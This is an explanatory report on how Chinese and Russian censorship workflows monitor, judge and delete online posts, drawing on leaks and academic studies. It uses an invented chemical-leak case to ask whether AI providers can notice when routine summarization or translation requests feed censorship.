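# How Ordinary AI Assistance Can Feed Censorship, and Whether Usage Policies Can Notice

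## How a post is found, judged and deleted

Internet censorship is the removal or restriction of online expression because a government wants it gone. In *Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson distinguish it from the content moderation that every large platform does. They define censorship by a company as acting on a government's formal or informal request or demand when refusal would bring real consequences. For example, a forum is censoring if it removes posts about a protest because the state could otherwise shut it down, but removing advertisements for its rivals is moderation.

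Most of what outsiders know about the daily routine of censorship comes from China, where former censors have leaked logs, researchers have sat in a local office, and one team built its own website to learn what the rules required. Outsiders also have files from Russia's media regulator. In both countries, an authority or a company follows a series of steps, called here a censorship workflow, to find, judge and remove expression for political reasons. Each step uses inputs from an earlier step or an outside supplier, such as alerts, summaries, keyword lists, translations or labelled examples. A general-purpose AI system can now produce most of these inputs on request.

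### Blocking, filtering and deletion

The bluntest way to silence people online is to shut off the network, which requires no knowledge of what anyone has written. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) records a sixteenth straight year of decline in global internet freedom and, in Iran, the longest nationwide shutdown in the survey's history.

*Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024) describes how China's network equipment rejects requests for banned addresses, steers users away from forbidden sites and resets a connection when a trigger word appears in the traffic. This border system, known as the "Great Firewall", does little about speech inside the country, because messages on WeChat, the dominant Chinese chat app, or Weibo, a microblogging site similar to Twitter, never cross the border. The platforms have to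 police that speech themselves.

They do so both before and after publication. When a user presses "send", software checks the text and either publishes it, rejects it or holds it for a person to read. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) set up a small Chinese social media site, bought standard forum software for it and asked the vendor's support staff how to comply with the rules. They concluded that most sites with automatic review matched posts against keywords, probably from hand-compiled lists. After a post is published, when others may already be sharing it, a human censor reads it, usually within about 24 hours, and decides whether to delete it.

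This last kind of censorship depends most on salience, meaning how much public attention a topic is drawing or is about to draw. Officials can list banned addresses or words in advance, but a censor who reviews published posts often starts from an event that officials did not foresee. The censor cannot read everything, so somebody has to decide which posts deserve attention. Weibo users wrote around 100 million posts a day in 2011, according to the state news agency. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Liu, 2026) reports that a 40-person censorship team there handled three million posts every 24 hours.

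Delay can also let a story spread beyond the censors' control. When two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, users reposted one student's plea for help more than 100,000 times within ten hours, and the Weibo censors could not keep up. In *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024), an officer in a county internet office describes a hospital scandal that produced 5,226 critical messages in a day. Once a story spreads that fast, the officer said, the office can do nothing, so "we always prefer muting it before it gets any attention". Filters also depend somewhat on timely information, since somebody must add the new words after each event. But a filter with an old list still catches old subjects, whereas a deletion team that has not heard of a new event does not know where to look.

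### A chemical leak in a county town

An invented case illustrates the steps. Late on a Tuesday evening, a storage tank leaks at a chemical plant in a county town in north-eastern China, where some residents write in Korean. The vapour smells of almonds. People post about the smell and their headaches, and a nurse films a crowded waiting room. Somebody jokes about the "almond weather", and by midnight the whole town is using that name for the leak. Few posts name the plant. A handful of people suggest meeting outside the county government on Saturday.

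After a chemical spill in November 2018 made 52 people ill in Quangang, a coastal district of Fujian province, censors quickly took down Weibo posts about it and users could not search for "Quangang carbon leak", according to TerraDaily's *Chemical spill leaves 52 ill in east China*. Investigators later found that the leak was ten times as large as first reported, according to Sixth Tone's *Chemical Spill Cover-Up Erodes Trust in Local Government*.

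The workflow begins with collecting posts, which in China is part of public opinion monitoring (*yuqing*). China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) defines *yuqing* as the systematic surveillance of online discussion to track, analyze and ultimately control public sentiment. Green and colleagues call this monitoring the "bedrock" of the censorship system. Internet offices, propaganda departments, universities, news organizations and private contractors all do it, mostly with programs that copy posts from public sites around the clock. The county office that Zhang and colleagues observed for three months in 2022 had seven formal employees and more than 60 platforms to watch, so it paid a private monitoring service. Collection relies on a watch list, which in that office typically held the names of the county, its leaders, its universities and its landmarks, along with the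 euphemisms and homophones that residents use for them. In the invented town, the list contains the names of the town and the plant but not "almond weather".

Software then groups the posts by subject and detects new or growing subjects, a task known as topic detection. A contractor usually supplies the tool, which uses the collected posts and a record of what is normal for the place. On the night of the leak, people in the county write 412 posts about a smell, against about 40 posts on all subjects on an ordinary night. Such a sudden rise on one topic is called a volume burst. Russian officials have used a more rigid scheme. Meduza's *The hunt for 'antimilitarism'* (2022), which draws on leaked files of the regulator Roskomnadzor, describes daily reports with a fixed set of "destabilizing topics" that stayed in the document even when monitors found nothing to put under them. The regulator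 sent these reports to the security service, the police and regional governments. The Agency's *The Largest Hack of Russian Censorship* (2023) describes other leaked reports that estimated the combined audience for all the posts on a topic, a crude measure of salience.

Somebody has to identify the event behind a burst, since the burst itself is only a number. King and colleagues treat this as a separate step, between spotting the burst and deciding whether to censor it. An analyst at the contractor or in the county office does this and needs local knowledge, such as that "almond weather" isn't about the weather, that the waiting room belongs to the clinic nearest the plant, and that the posts in Korean are about the same smell.

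Then comes a judgement of risk. Analysts grade the trend against a scale; the propaganda department in the city of Fuzhou used four tiers, from "mild" to "deep" crisis, each with its own response. If the danger looks serious, they pass it to the office above them, which may bring in the police. A county official has good reason to read what arrives. A central directive of 2016 made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to public opinion incidents, as Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, notes, and the officials whom Zhang and colleagues watched dreaded a superior finding a problem first. The input is the morning summary. In the invented town it reads:

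> There were 412 posts about a chemical smell between 22:00 and 07:00. Residents call it "almond weather". They mainly complain of headaches, nausea and getting no information from the plant. The most shared post is a nurse's video from the clinic, with 9,000 reposts and rising. Eleven posts propose a gathering at the county government on Saturday. The suggested grade is moderate.

Nothing in those lines concerns deletion. An official who wanted to evacuate the streets near the plant would find them just as useful. Under Party guidance, deletion is a last resort, but Green and colleagues add that local officials often delete posts anyway to keep order and protect their careers.

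If this official decides that a topic must go, the next step is a directive, an instruction from an authority to platforms or media to remove, limit or promote content. The decision also starts the deletion pipeline, the last part of the workflow, which ends with the removal of individual posts. Directives can be detailed. After the Wenzhou crash, the authorities told media to use only official death tolls, to run stories about blood donors and free taxi rides, and to leave the causes alone. In August 2023 they ordered platforms to remove material about a band called Slap, including its lyrics, hashtags and merchandise, and listed songs by title. Posts that attacked the band could stay. Whoever drafts such an order needs to know what people are sharing and under what name. The public sees directives mainly through leaks. China Digital Times, which collects and translates them, warns that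 officials sometimes give them orally, so the published wording may be inexact.

A county office cannot normally issue an order of this kind to a national platform. It can ask a higher office for help, but it loses some standing by doing so. The office studied by Zhang and colleagues handled everyday complaints differently. About 100 people, most of them on loan from other departments, used their personal accounts to report the same post within minutes of each other. In one week they reported 301 posts this way, and the platforms removed 286. For the almond weather, the county official telephones the province, which instructs the platforms.

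At the platform, employees have to turn the instruction into something that software and shift workers can apply. *The business of censorship* (2016), a Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) report that draws on several hundred pages of leaked Weibo logs, describes how this worked at Weibo. A government relations specialist at its parent company received orders from state agencies through messaging apps and passed them to the managers of the censorship department, who wrote instructions for each shift. The state doesn't provide a master list of banned words, so each company compiles its own and needs to know which words people are actually using. Searching for "almond weather" together with the name of the town would find the right posts, while searching for "almond" alone would also bring up recipes.

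Some platforms also use a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories and is often trained on labelled examples. It can catch posts that contain no listed word, but it may still miss a new nickname. In *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Law (2026) writes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read."

In the next stage, review and deletion, software scans the posts first and people settle the unclear cases. At Weibo in 2011, the system automatically blocked the most sensitive phrases and marked them in red, and it marked milder words in orange for an employee to read. Censors could delete a post, hide it from search, make it visible only to its author, stop others from sharing it or ban the user. When readers protested in 2013 over a censored editorial in the newspaper *Southern Weekly*, Weibo's managers told staff mainly to prevent sharing and to hide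 only the extreme posts. They also told staff "Do not overkill", since heavy censorship drives users to competitors. This stage requires the shift instruction and enough context to apply it. In the invented town, censors delete the calls for a Saturday gathering, hide the nurse's video from everyone but the nurse, and leave up complaints about headaches but prevent anyone from sharing them.

Finally, the censors report on their work. The county team that Zhang and colleagues followed sent in a screenshot for each successful removal, and its superiors expected hourly figures and a daily summary. Weibo's censors labelled the accounts they had acted against by subject, such as "Southern Weekly" and "politics". Roskomnadzor counted 150,000 deleted posts in the first nine and a half months of the war in Ukraine, according to The Agency, and complained in the same document that YouTube and Telegram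 had refused some of its demands. Chinese platforms also report influential users to the authorities, as Batke and Edelson describe. These reports draw on a record of what the censors removed and what they missed. Some of that record is used again at the start of the workflow, as when "almond weather" goes onto the county's watch list on Wednesday evening.

### Five requests

Much of the office work in this story is reading and writing. On the morning after the leak, an analyst at the monitoring contractor could give a good part of it to an AI system, in five requests:

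1. Summarize these 412 posts in one paragraph, with the most common complaints at the top.
2. Group the posts by topic and count how many fall into each group.
3. Explain what people in this town mean by "almond weather".
4. Translate these twelve posts from Korean into Chinese.
5. Polish this report so that a busy official can read it in two minutes.

The groups and counts measure the burst. The explanation of the nickname helps to identify the event, and hours later the nickname can become a keyword. The translation brings in posts that the analyst could not read, and the summary and the polished report are what the official sees before deciding anything. None of the five requests mentions censorship. A journalist trying to find out how many people had fallen ill might send the same requests, word for word, and so might a county health office deciding where to send doctors. The wording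 alone may not be enough to tell how likely each of them is to be the sender.

The company that runs the AI system, its provider, therefore has to decide how to handle ordinary requests that may still help someone else delete the posts. One view is that the provider should judge the request, and help unless the content of that request or conversation shows a censor's purpose. Another is that it should judge the pattern of use, looking across many requests, conversations and accounts for signs of misuse that no single one shows. A third is that it should judge the customer, and decide whom to serve by finding out who they are and what they will do with the output.

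## What research shows about how censors choose their targets

In the fictional story of the chemical leak, the censors could do nothing until somebody noticed the burst of posts and worked out what "almond weather" meant. But real censors may rely mostly on fixed lists of forbidden words and people. If they do, a summary of the morning's posts is of little use to them, and an AI provider that helps write one has little to worry about.

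Researchers have measured deletions on Chinese platforms closely enough to test ideas about how censors choose their targets. Most of their best data come from 2011 to 2013, so they cover an older generation of platforms and tools. Researchers still disagree about what the censors were trying to achieve.

### Bursts and deletions in 2011

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) draws on posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, collected in the first half of 2011 with infrastructure from Crimson Hexagon, a company that sold social media analysis. The researchers' programs downloaded posts before the censors had read them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. Deletions were easy to detect because many sites put up a notice in place of a deleted post. The study covered blogs and forums but not microblogs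 such as Weibo.

Researchers have tried to decide between two theories of which posts a government deletes. Under the "state critique" theory, it deletes posts that criticize it. Under the "collective action potential" theory, it deletes posts about events that could bring people together outside its control, whatever opinion the posts express.

The researchers used keywords to sort the posts into 85 topic areas, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei and the one-child policy to an online video game. They gathered about 3.7 million posts and drew a random sample of 127,283 for closer analysis. Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall. The researchers had rated each topic's sensitivity in advance, but these ratings were a poor guide to what censors deleted. The deletion rate was 24% in the most sensitive topics, 17% in the middle group and 16% in the least sensitive.

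Timing was a much better guide. For each topic area, King and colleagues plotted the number of posts per day over six months and looked for days that stood out. Their method gave almost the same answer as a simple rule that counts as a burst any period when volume was more than three standard deviations above the average for the rest of the six months. (The standard deviation measures how much the daily counts usually differ from their average.) If people in the invented county normally write 40 posts a day, with a standard deviation of 15, the threshold is 85, which the 412 posts about the smell far exceed. The rule produced 87 bursts, in 67 of the 85 topic areas.

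The researchers then read the posts in each burst and identified the event behind it, which they found easy. They put each event into one of five classes: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. An event had collective action potential if it met any of three conditions:

- it involved protest or crowds outside the internet;
- it related to people who had organized or incited such action before;
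- it related to nationalist feeling that had led to protest before.

Two coders who worked separately agreed on 86 of the 87 events.

The researchers compared the percentage of posts deleted within each burst with the percentage deleted outside bursts. On average, the rate within bursts was 27 percentage points higher for events with collective action potential, 1 point lower for policy and 4 points lower for other news. Censors typically deleted 3–5% of posts outside bursts, so they deleted roughly 30% during a burst about a protest.

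Some of the heavily censored events had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that its iodine would protect them from radiation. The rumour criticised nobody, but censors deleted many posts about it. They censored a burst of online protest over ethnic stereotypes in *Kung Fu Panda 2* much less heavily, and that protest was unlikely to bring crowds together in public.

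Whether a post attacked or supported the state made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted it. They deleted about 80% of each kind of post about three events with collective action potential, and about 10% of each kind about three policy topics. For example, they removed a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's laws on housing demolition, but left up one that called the government of Yulin "shameless with greed".

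These results support only part of the claim that deletion depends on knowing what is salient. High volume alone did not lead to deletion. A program that only counted posts would have flagged those about food prices and a new Disney theme park, which the censors left alone. The censors had to know what each burst was about, and a summary can provide that kind of information.

King and colleagues also could not see how the censors got that knowledge. Police called to a riot know about it without reading any posts, and they can telephone the propaganda department. The riot would then cause both the burst of posts and the deletions, and the figures would look the same as if a monitoring team had spotted the burst first.

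King and colleagues inferred a procedure in which censors group posts by topic, detect a burst, identify the event behind it, search for keywords connected with that event and read the results by hand. Censors have to read the results because a keyword search also returns unrelated posts. After the June 2011 riots in Zengcheng, for example, a search for the town's name would also have returned posts about its lychee harvest. The researchers write that the actual procedure is "of course not observed" and that they based their version on conversations with people in and near the censorship system. Their version also closely follows the steps they had used to analyze their own data. After they circulated a draft, they received messages confirming the account, but they do not say from whom.

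### The 2013 experiment

Programs that collect published posts miss any post that software blocks before publication. To fill this gap, King and colleagues ran an experiment, which they reported in 2014 along with a forum they had built to learn how censorship is done. They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 handwritten posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. In each round, an account posted once about an event with collective action potential and once about something else in the news. The researchers randomized whether the account supported the government in the first post and criticized it in the second, or the reverse.

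The four events were the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had burned herself to death in protest, a village revolt over land, a deadly clash in Xinjiang, and the release of an Ai Weiwei album. Posts about them were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about the other subjects. Whether a post supported or criticized the government again made almost no difference.

The software held many posts but was not very good at choosing them. Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some posts for review. They held 40% of everything the researchers submitted, and 63% of those posts never appeared. Yet King and colleagues estimated that this review added only 0.3 percentage points to the heavier censorship of collective action, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The software even held slightly more posts in favour of the government than against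 it, probably because supporters used the word "corruption" more often, in praise of the fight against it. People had to correct these mistakes afterwards.

King and colleagues worked out which words had probably caused the software to hold their posts, and compared them with a software supplier's list dated April 2013. The only words missing from the list were connected with events after April. Somebody had evidently kept adding words to the lists as new events occurred, rather than relying on old ones.

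The software on the researchers' own forum reviewed no posts by default and left the operator to decide what to censor. The operator could hold posts by keyword, user, internet address or section of the forum, and could delete posts in bulk by date, author, length or keyword. Bulk deletion by keyword takes very little work, but the operator has to know the keyword. The supplier's staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and King and colleagues used that ratio to estimate that Chinese companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

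The researchers also tested cases just outside their theory. Posts about a protest in Hong Kong, and about a campaign against child abuse that had spread mainly online, drew no measurable extra censorship. After President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant in December 2013, the researchers collected 82,280 posts about the visit. Although the event was extremely salient and many posts attacked Xi personally, censors deleted 18% of the critical posts and 14% of the supportive ones, a gap small enough to be chance.

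Ai Weiwei's album fits the theory less well. Although it was not a protest, King and colleagues counted it as an event with collective action potential, only because he had mobilized people before. Their definition therefore depends partly on who is involved, even though they present the theory as one about events.

### How fast Weibo deleted posts in 2012

Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, measured how quickly censors deleted posts, which the blog studies had left out. They identified about 3,500 Weibo users whose posts often disappeared and checked each user's page every minute from 20 July to 8 September 2012. Almost 30% of the deletions came within half an hour of posting and more than 90% within a day. Deletions were most common between five and ten minutes after posting.

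A post can be deleted within eight minutes even if its subject has already drawn attention. If censors received orders about a flood that morning, for example, the ten-thousandth post about it can disappear in minutes. The time that matters is how long a new subject lasts before censors target it. Zhu and colleagues estimated this too, by counting the hours between the first post on a topic among their users and the start of heavy deletion. The table gives some of the results.

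| Date in 2012 | Leading topic among deleted posts | Hours until heavy deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August | Group sex scandal | 0.78 |
| 27 July | 37 deaths in the Beijing rainstorms | 0.82 |
| 28 July | Qidong | 1.18 |
| 31 July | Judicial independence | 2.00 |
| 7 August | Death of the village leader Qian Yunhui | 10.87 |
| 20 July | Support for Syrian rebels | 21.32 |
| 4 August | Abuses of the one-child policy | 33.42 |
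| 13 August | "Corpse plants" in Dalian | 532.50 |

Zhu and colleagues concluded that censors moved fastest on topics that were also popular across Weibo, such as the rainstorms and the sex scandal. This supports the view that censors choose targets by salience, but the pattern is loose. Deletion took almost 11 hours for the death of Qian Yunhui, which was a popular topic, but two hours for judicial independence, which was not. The researchers also dated the start of each wave of deletion by hand. Popular posts have more readers who might complain, so the censors may have been responding to complaints rather than to popularity itself.

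The same data contain a clearer case of deletion that followed a discovery. Between 3:25 and 3:30 a.m. on 27 July, Weibo removed 44 posts containing the phrase "37 people", which probably referred to the death toll in the rainstorms. The posts came from different users, shared no pictures and had been online for two to five days. Somebody had decided that the number was a problem, and Weibo used a keyword search to find the posts that mentioned it.

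ChinaFile's *Weibo Whack-a-Mole* draws on a project that followed 120,000 Weibo accounts through 2017. It describes censors who sometimes shut down a topic at its height, then ignored posts on it once the rush had passed. A list of banned subjects would produce that pattern only if somebody kept changing it.

### Disputes over targets

Censors may have made finer distinctions than the 2013 study could detect. According to logs that CPJ obtained, Weibo's managers told staff on 13 June 2011 how to handle posts about a clash between street vendors and security guards in Guangzhou, apparently the same unrest as the Zengcheng riots. Staff were to leave alone official reports, stories of police bravery and calls for peace, but censor rumours that a pregnant woman had died. If few people had forwarded a plain account of the clash, staff were to block sharing of it at first. They were to ask a supervisor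 about widely forwarded posts they were unsure of.

King and colleagues had predicted that censors would remove all posts about such an event, whichever side the posts took. Their evidence came from blogs and forums, so each account may be right about the platforms it covers. But on Weibo, at least, the censor needed to know which event each post concerned, what it said and how far it had spread.

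A post may also survive because somebody failed to delete it. *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) analyzed leaked Weibo documents and found that the company disobeyed 16% of government directives, mainly because it feared being stricter than its competitor Tencent. Individual employees disobeyed too. Made in China Journal's *Me and My Censor* describes a Weibo censor, Liu Lipeng, who spent four months of 2013 letting posts pile up by the thousand and then releasing them all with one click. Such cases make the posts left online weaker evidence of what the government wanted. They weaken the finding about bursts less, since disobedience alone would not explain why deletion rose for protests and stayed flat for policy.

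*Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) looks at which users censors target, rather than which events. It draws on 8,427 entries from Weibo's censorship logs and analyzes those from 2012 to see when managers told staff to report a user to the authorities. Orders that mentioned a user's influence were the most likely to include this instruction, and orders that mentioned extreme or inciting language, or the number of reposts, were also more likely to include it. Whether the subject was collective action, the government or local corruption had no significant effect.

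In March 2012, for example, Weibo users were gossiping that the television host Yang Lan had become an American citizen. Managers told staff to delete the posts of "small users" and report the "big users". During a taxi strike in Hangzhou that August, managers told staff to let the news circulate, hide posts that incited people or appealed to other cities, and report the original poster.

The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because Gallagher and Miller measured reports to the authorities, whereas King and colleagues measured deletions. A censor can delete a thousand ordinary posts about a rumour and report only the most famous author. Still, the taxi order shows that Weibo allowed news of a strike, which a simple reading of the 2013 theory would not predict. Some of these influential users were known in advance, which also matters for monitoring because a list of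 them can last for months, whereas repost counts change by the hour.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, challenged the claim that censors tolerate criticism. They noticed that many posts in the 2013 sample appeared while the government was asking the public to comment on policy proposals. If a ministry invites objections to a draft rule and thousands of them stay online, this shows that the ministry tolerates criticism it requested, but it is little evidence of how the ministry treats other criticism. After reanalyzing the data, Gueorguiev and Malesky called for "a more conservative version" of the original thesis rather than rejecting it.

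*Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018), a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, found that they tended to tolerate complaints about the government's performance but block challenges to the Party's leading role. They were far more likely to block posts that combined the two. The sample is small, and choices in a survey may differ from choices at work, but a censor could apply this distinction to a single post without knowing how many people were discussing it.

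Tai and Fu (2020), in *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, compared 2,280 censored WeChat articles with similar articles that had not been censored. They argue that specific, conflict-laden articles can give readers a focal point, something they can all converge on without arranging it. In the invented town, an article that named the plant, its manager and the clinic would provide a focal point, unlike a general complaint about pollution. A censor needs to know the local details to tell the two apart.

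Censors' choices also depend on the setting. WeChat is partly private, since people use it to talk with friends and in groups. *Censorship in the Semi-private Domain* (Ji and Bowersox, 2022) reports an experiment there in which censors were equally hostile to criticism and to calls for collective action. On that evidence, the tolerance of criticism that King and colleagues found on public sites does not extend to private conversation.

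More recent work suggests that much censorship isn't aimed at political threats. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarizes a study by Zirui Yang, who argues that Chinese censorship reaches well beyond criticism and collective action, and that this makes people see it as normal and oppose it less. If Yang is right, some deletions work because they are routine, and for those the censor needs no special knowledge of what the public is talking about that day.

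None of these disputes refutes the idea that censors follow public attention, but they make it harder to say what share of censors' work depends on it. Nobody has measured that share directly.

### Why rulers leave criticism up and read it

A central government has trouble finding out what its local officials are doing because those officials write the reports. A county chief who has let a factory poison a river is unlikely to report it. Angry posts from the county give the central government another source of information. King and colleagues point out that if severe criticism keeps coming from one place, the leadership can replace the official responsible and look responsive, which may do more to prevent unrest than filling the internet with good news.

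Several political scientists had already made versions of this argument. King and colleagues cite Martin Dimitrov, who argues that regimes collapse when people stop bringing them grievances, since silence can mean that people no longer regard the state as legitimate. They also cite a formal model by Peter Lorentzen, in which a regime allows enough media freedom to limit local corruption but censors enough to remain stable. Open complaint exposes bad officials, but it also lets people discover how many others share their anger. A ruler who wants the information without this danger will therefore allow complaints but delete posts that plan gatherings.

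That policy needs more monitoring than a total ban would. A government could delete much criticism using lists of names and words, but to keep the useful part it has to understand what people mean and notice when a complaint is turning into a gathering. Gallagher and Miller report that on 12 April 2012, during the scandal over the fallen politician Bo Xilai, the authorities wanted figures from Weibo at 10:00, 18:00 and 23:00. Staff had to sort the censored posts into those that supported Bo, ridiculed him or repeated foreign news, which gave the authorities a rough opinion poll based on posts the public could no longer read.

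Permitting criticism mainly benefits the central government, and local officials often see it differently. In 2022, the county office described earlier was getting platforms to remove everyday complaints that higher officials might have wanted to see. The value of criticism to the ruler may explain why Beijing permits it, but it does not protect a resident whose county chief wants to keep complaints from reaching Beijing.

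The same monitoring supports several responses other than deletion. Qin, Stromberg and Wu estimated that Weibo in the early 2010s had 600,000 accounts with government ties, which wrote 4% of all posts about politics and economics. They concluded that the government was weighing threats to its stability against the value of information from ordinary people. In their data, a simple, inexpensive method could predict most of the protests and strikes a day before they happened. When people in Chengdu called for a demonstration on Saturday, 4 May 2013, against a chemical project, the city government noticed and made that Saturday and Sunday working days.

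Officials can also use what they learn to write propaganda. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives to the media and found that, over the years, the authorities banned fewer reports and more often gave guidance on how to cover a story. Pan, in *Controlling China's Digital Ecosystem*, describes guiding public opinion after sudden events as one of the Party's two goals in controlling digital information, and lists both deleting content and creating it among the Party's means. In a working paper, Talgatova (2026) likewise treats producing and steering information as part of the same set of tools as restricting it.

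The note about the almond weather could therefore lead to an inspection of the storage tanks, a reassuring broadcast, a police visit to the nurse or an order to delete her video. A single office may order several of these on the same morning.

### Which deletions need fresh knowledge

Some censorship doesn't depend on news events. On the sites that King and colleagues studied in 2011, deletion rates for pornography and criticism of the censors stayed high for the whole six months, with or without a burst. Weibo also blocked phrases automatically, regardless of bursts; "Tiananmen massacre" was one of them, according to China Books Review (2026). Officials can also prepare well ahead for anniversaries and Party congresses, because the dates are known.

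Censors can also work from a list of people, since deleting everything a known dissident writes requires little more than the dissident's name. Zhu and colleagues followed a group of Weibo users in 2012 and found that those who had more posts deleted also tended to have them deleted faster. This suggests that Weibo was watching those users, though they may simply have kept using the same forbidden words. Weibo closed more than 300 of the accounts in the study within about two months.

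In other cases, the authorities know about an event before the public does, usually because they are about to cause it. Ai Weiwei was arrested on 3 April 2011, and nothing in the news had suggested it would happen. King and colleagues projected from the earlier trend that about 10% of posts about him would be deleted that day. The actual rate was more than twice as high, and it had begun to climb in the days before. Deletions also fell before a surprise agreement with Vietnam in June 2011, and departed from their trend before the demotion of Bo Xilai's police chief in February 2012. These are only three cases, and the researchers looked for the pattern after the fact. But they fit the idea that officials sometimes warn censors in advance, in which case the censors don't need a monitoring report.

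Authorities most need fresh information when something happens that they did not plan, such as an accident, a local protest or panic buying of salt. Even then, the police or a factory manager may tell them about it. Online monitoring has the clearest advantage over these sources when the event is mostly talk, or when local officials are hiding it. It is also the obvious way to learn how far a post has spread, which Weibo's managers considered in 2011 when deciding how harshly to treat a post.

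Standing bans need updating as well, because people keep inventing new names for old subjects. In the summer of 2012, Weibo users wrote "June Fourth", the date of the Tiananmen killings, with an extra character in the middle, and the name of President Hu Jintao with a pair of brackets in place of one character. Others used a mocking name for China, written with a character that looks like "heaven" but can be read as "bastard". On 22 August, Weibo deleted 14 posts containing that name within a few minutes of each other, including some that had been online for weeks. Zhu and colleagues think a censor had probably just discovered the name.

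## How AI monitoring and summarization feed deletion

Zhu and colleagues supposed that a Weibo censor came across the mocking name for China in a post. Officials outside the platforms see far fewer posts, and many pay someone else to read posts for them. In China, many suppliers compete for this work, and they have begun to build language models, AI systems that read and write text, into their products.

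### The public opinion monitoring industry

China's online monitoring industry grew out of a scandal. In June 2007, parents searching for missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that had held more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in slave-like conditions. Anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. By 2008, China Media Project writes, the new industry was collecting posts and warning clients of the next such story. In 2013, 57% of its clients were local governments.

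ChinaFile's *Message Control* analyzes about 3,100 government procurement notices and related documents, dated from January 2007 to August 2020. The most frequent buyers were propaganda departments and their news offices, followed by the police. Courts, hospitals, universities, tax offices and the Export-Import Bank of China also bought monitoring, mainly to find out what people were saying about them. In Beijing, about 40 Party and state offices each sought their own system. The traffic police in Lanzhou wanted the whole internet watched 24 hours a day for mentions of their office. Such a buyer has much in common with a company worried about its brand, and ChinaFile notes that Western firms such as Meltwater and Brandwatch offer similar monitoring. This business is called social listening, and it involves collecting and analyzing public social media posts for clients.

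In 2017 the propaganda department in Fuzhou asked to be told about subjects including industrial accidents, pollution, demonstrations, petitions, attacks on the Party committee and anything that affected the city's reputation, even its place in city rankings. Buyers of such monitoring usually wanted alerts by phone or chat app, daily, weekly and monthly reports, and a running commentary during a crisis, with advice on how to respond. The Beijing traffic police expected 10 to 15 bulletins a day on sensitive opinion and asked for at least three analysts to keep watch around the clock.

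Procurement notices record what a buyer asked for, which may not be what the contractor delivered. Some repeat each other's wording, so buyers may have copied their specifications from other offices. The police in a Fujian county asked for software that would collect new posts in under a minute. Their notice shows how much they valued speed, but it isn't evidence that anyone achieved it.

In her April 2026 study for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, Ohlberg describes a market that no single supplier dominates. Many of the companies are offshoots of official media or of research institutes. One of them, GoLaxy, was advertising a monitoring system by 2009, citing the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as a reason officials needed it. Several suppliers now build their products on language models such as DeepSeek's R1, which is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on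 their own machines. GoLaxy is among the companies that claim, as a selling point, that DeepSeek's models have made their monitoring more effective. Ohlberg finds that most of the industry's systems for posting comments still depend on human operators.

### Two leaks from inside the offices

Procurement notices show what monitoring buyers plan to buy. Two large leaks, one from China and one from Russia, show offices that both monitored posts and had them removed.

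The Chinese files came from a hacker group that calls itself CCP Unmasked. They are the basis of *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor*, which ProPublica and the New York Times published jointly in 2020. Over 3,200 of the files are directives, and some 1,800 are memos or other papers. These came from the Hangzhou offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The leak also contains documents and code from Urun Big Data Services, which sells monitoring software to local governments. The reporters independently verified many of the documents.

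The most detailed example concerns Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom the police had punished for warning about a new virus. When news of his death from COVID-19 spread on 7 February 2020, the regulator ordered news sites not to send push notifications about it and told platforms to gradually remove his name from trending topics. It tolerated some grief, but a directive the next day cited a video of Li's mother tearfully remembering him as an example of unacceptable material. Soon afterwards, the regulator told local offices to look out for "posts with pictures of candles, people wearing masks, an entirely black image". Online memorials began to disappear in larger numbers.

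Such a specific order suggests that someone had been looking closely at what the mourners posted, and a list of forbidden words would have caught none of those pictures.

The same offices also monitored what people posted. Staff in Hangzhou appear to have used Urun's software to search for words such as "virus" and "pneumonia" together with place names, and the software let them tag posts for further review. They marked some videos for removal, including one of a quarantined child crying for her mother. One district reported having 1,500 "cybersoldiers" monitoring closed chat groups on WeChat. In Guangzhou, a document about Urun's software listed commenters' pay as $25 for an original post of more than 400 characters, one cent for a repost and 40 cents for flagging a negative comment for deletion.

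Much of the offices' reporting had no obvious connection with deletion. One district reported that residents were worried about rubbish left by people returning from infected areas, and another that parents doubted the schools' precautions. Later reports dealt with noisy building sites and a flooded railway station. ProPublica does not trace the removal of any post to a particular report, but it shows that the same offices read posts, reported on them and ordered removals, so the reading probably informed the orders. The tools were also simple. According to ProPublica, Urun's software found posts by keyword and relied on workers to tag them.

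In November 2022 the Belarusian group Cyberpartisans took two terabytes of files from the General Radio Frequency Center, a division of Roskomnadzor, according to DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* (2023). The center's public task is to manage radio frequencies, but IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023) describes how it also monitors the internet, writes reports on "prohibited information" and blocks it.

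The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works* reports that the center looked every day for criticism of President Putin, speculation about his health, rumours of mobilization and news of regional protests. A second article by IStories (2023) adds that staff compiled reports on dissent region by region and predicted which events would provoke more criticism. They sent reports to their superiors through an internal messaging app, which also connected them with prosecutors, the police and the security service. The center counted both the posts it found and the posts that were deleted. The document that listed 150,000 deleted posts also claimed that the center had found 160,000 "fake" ones, but the two figures may not describe the same posts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

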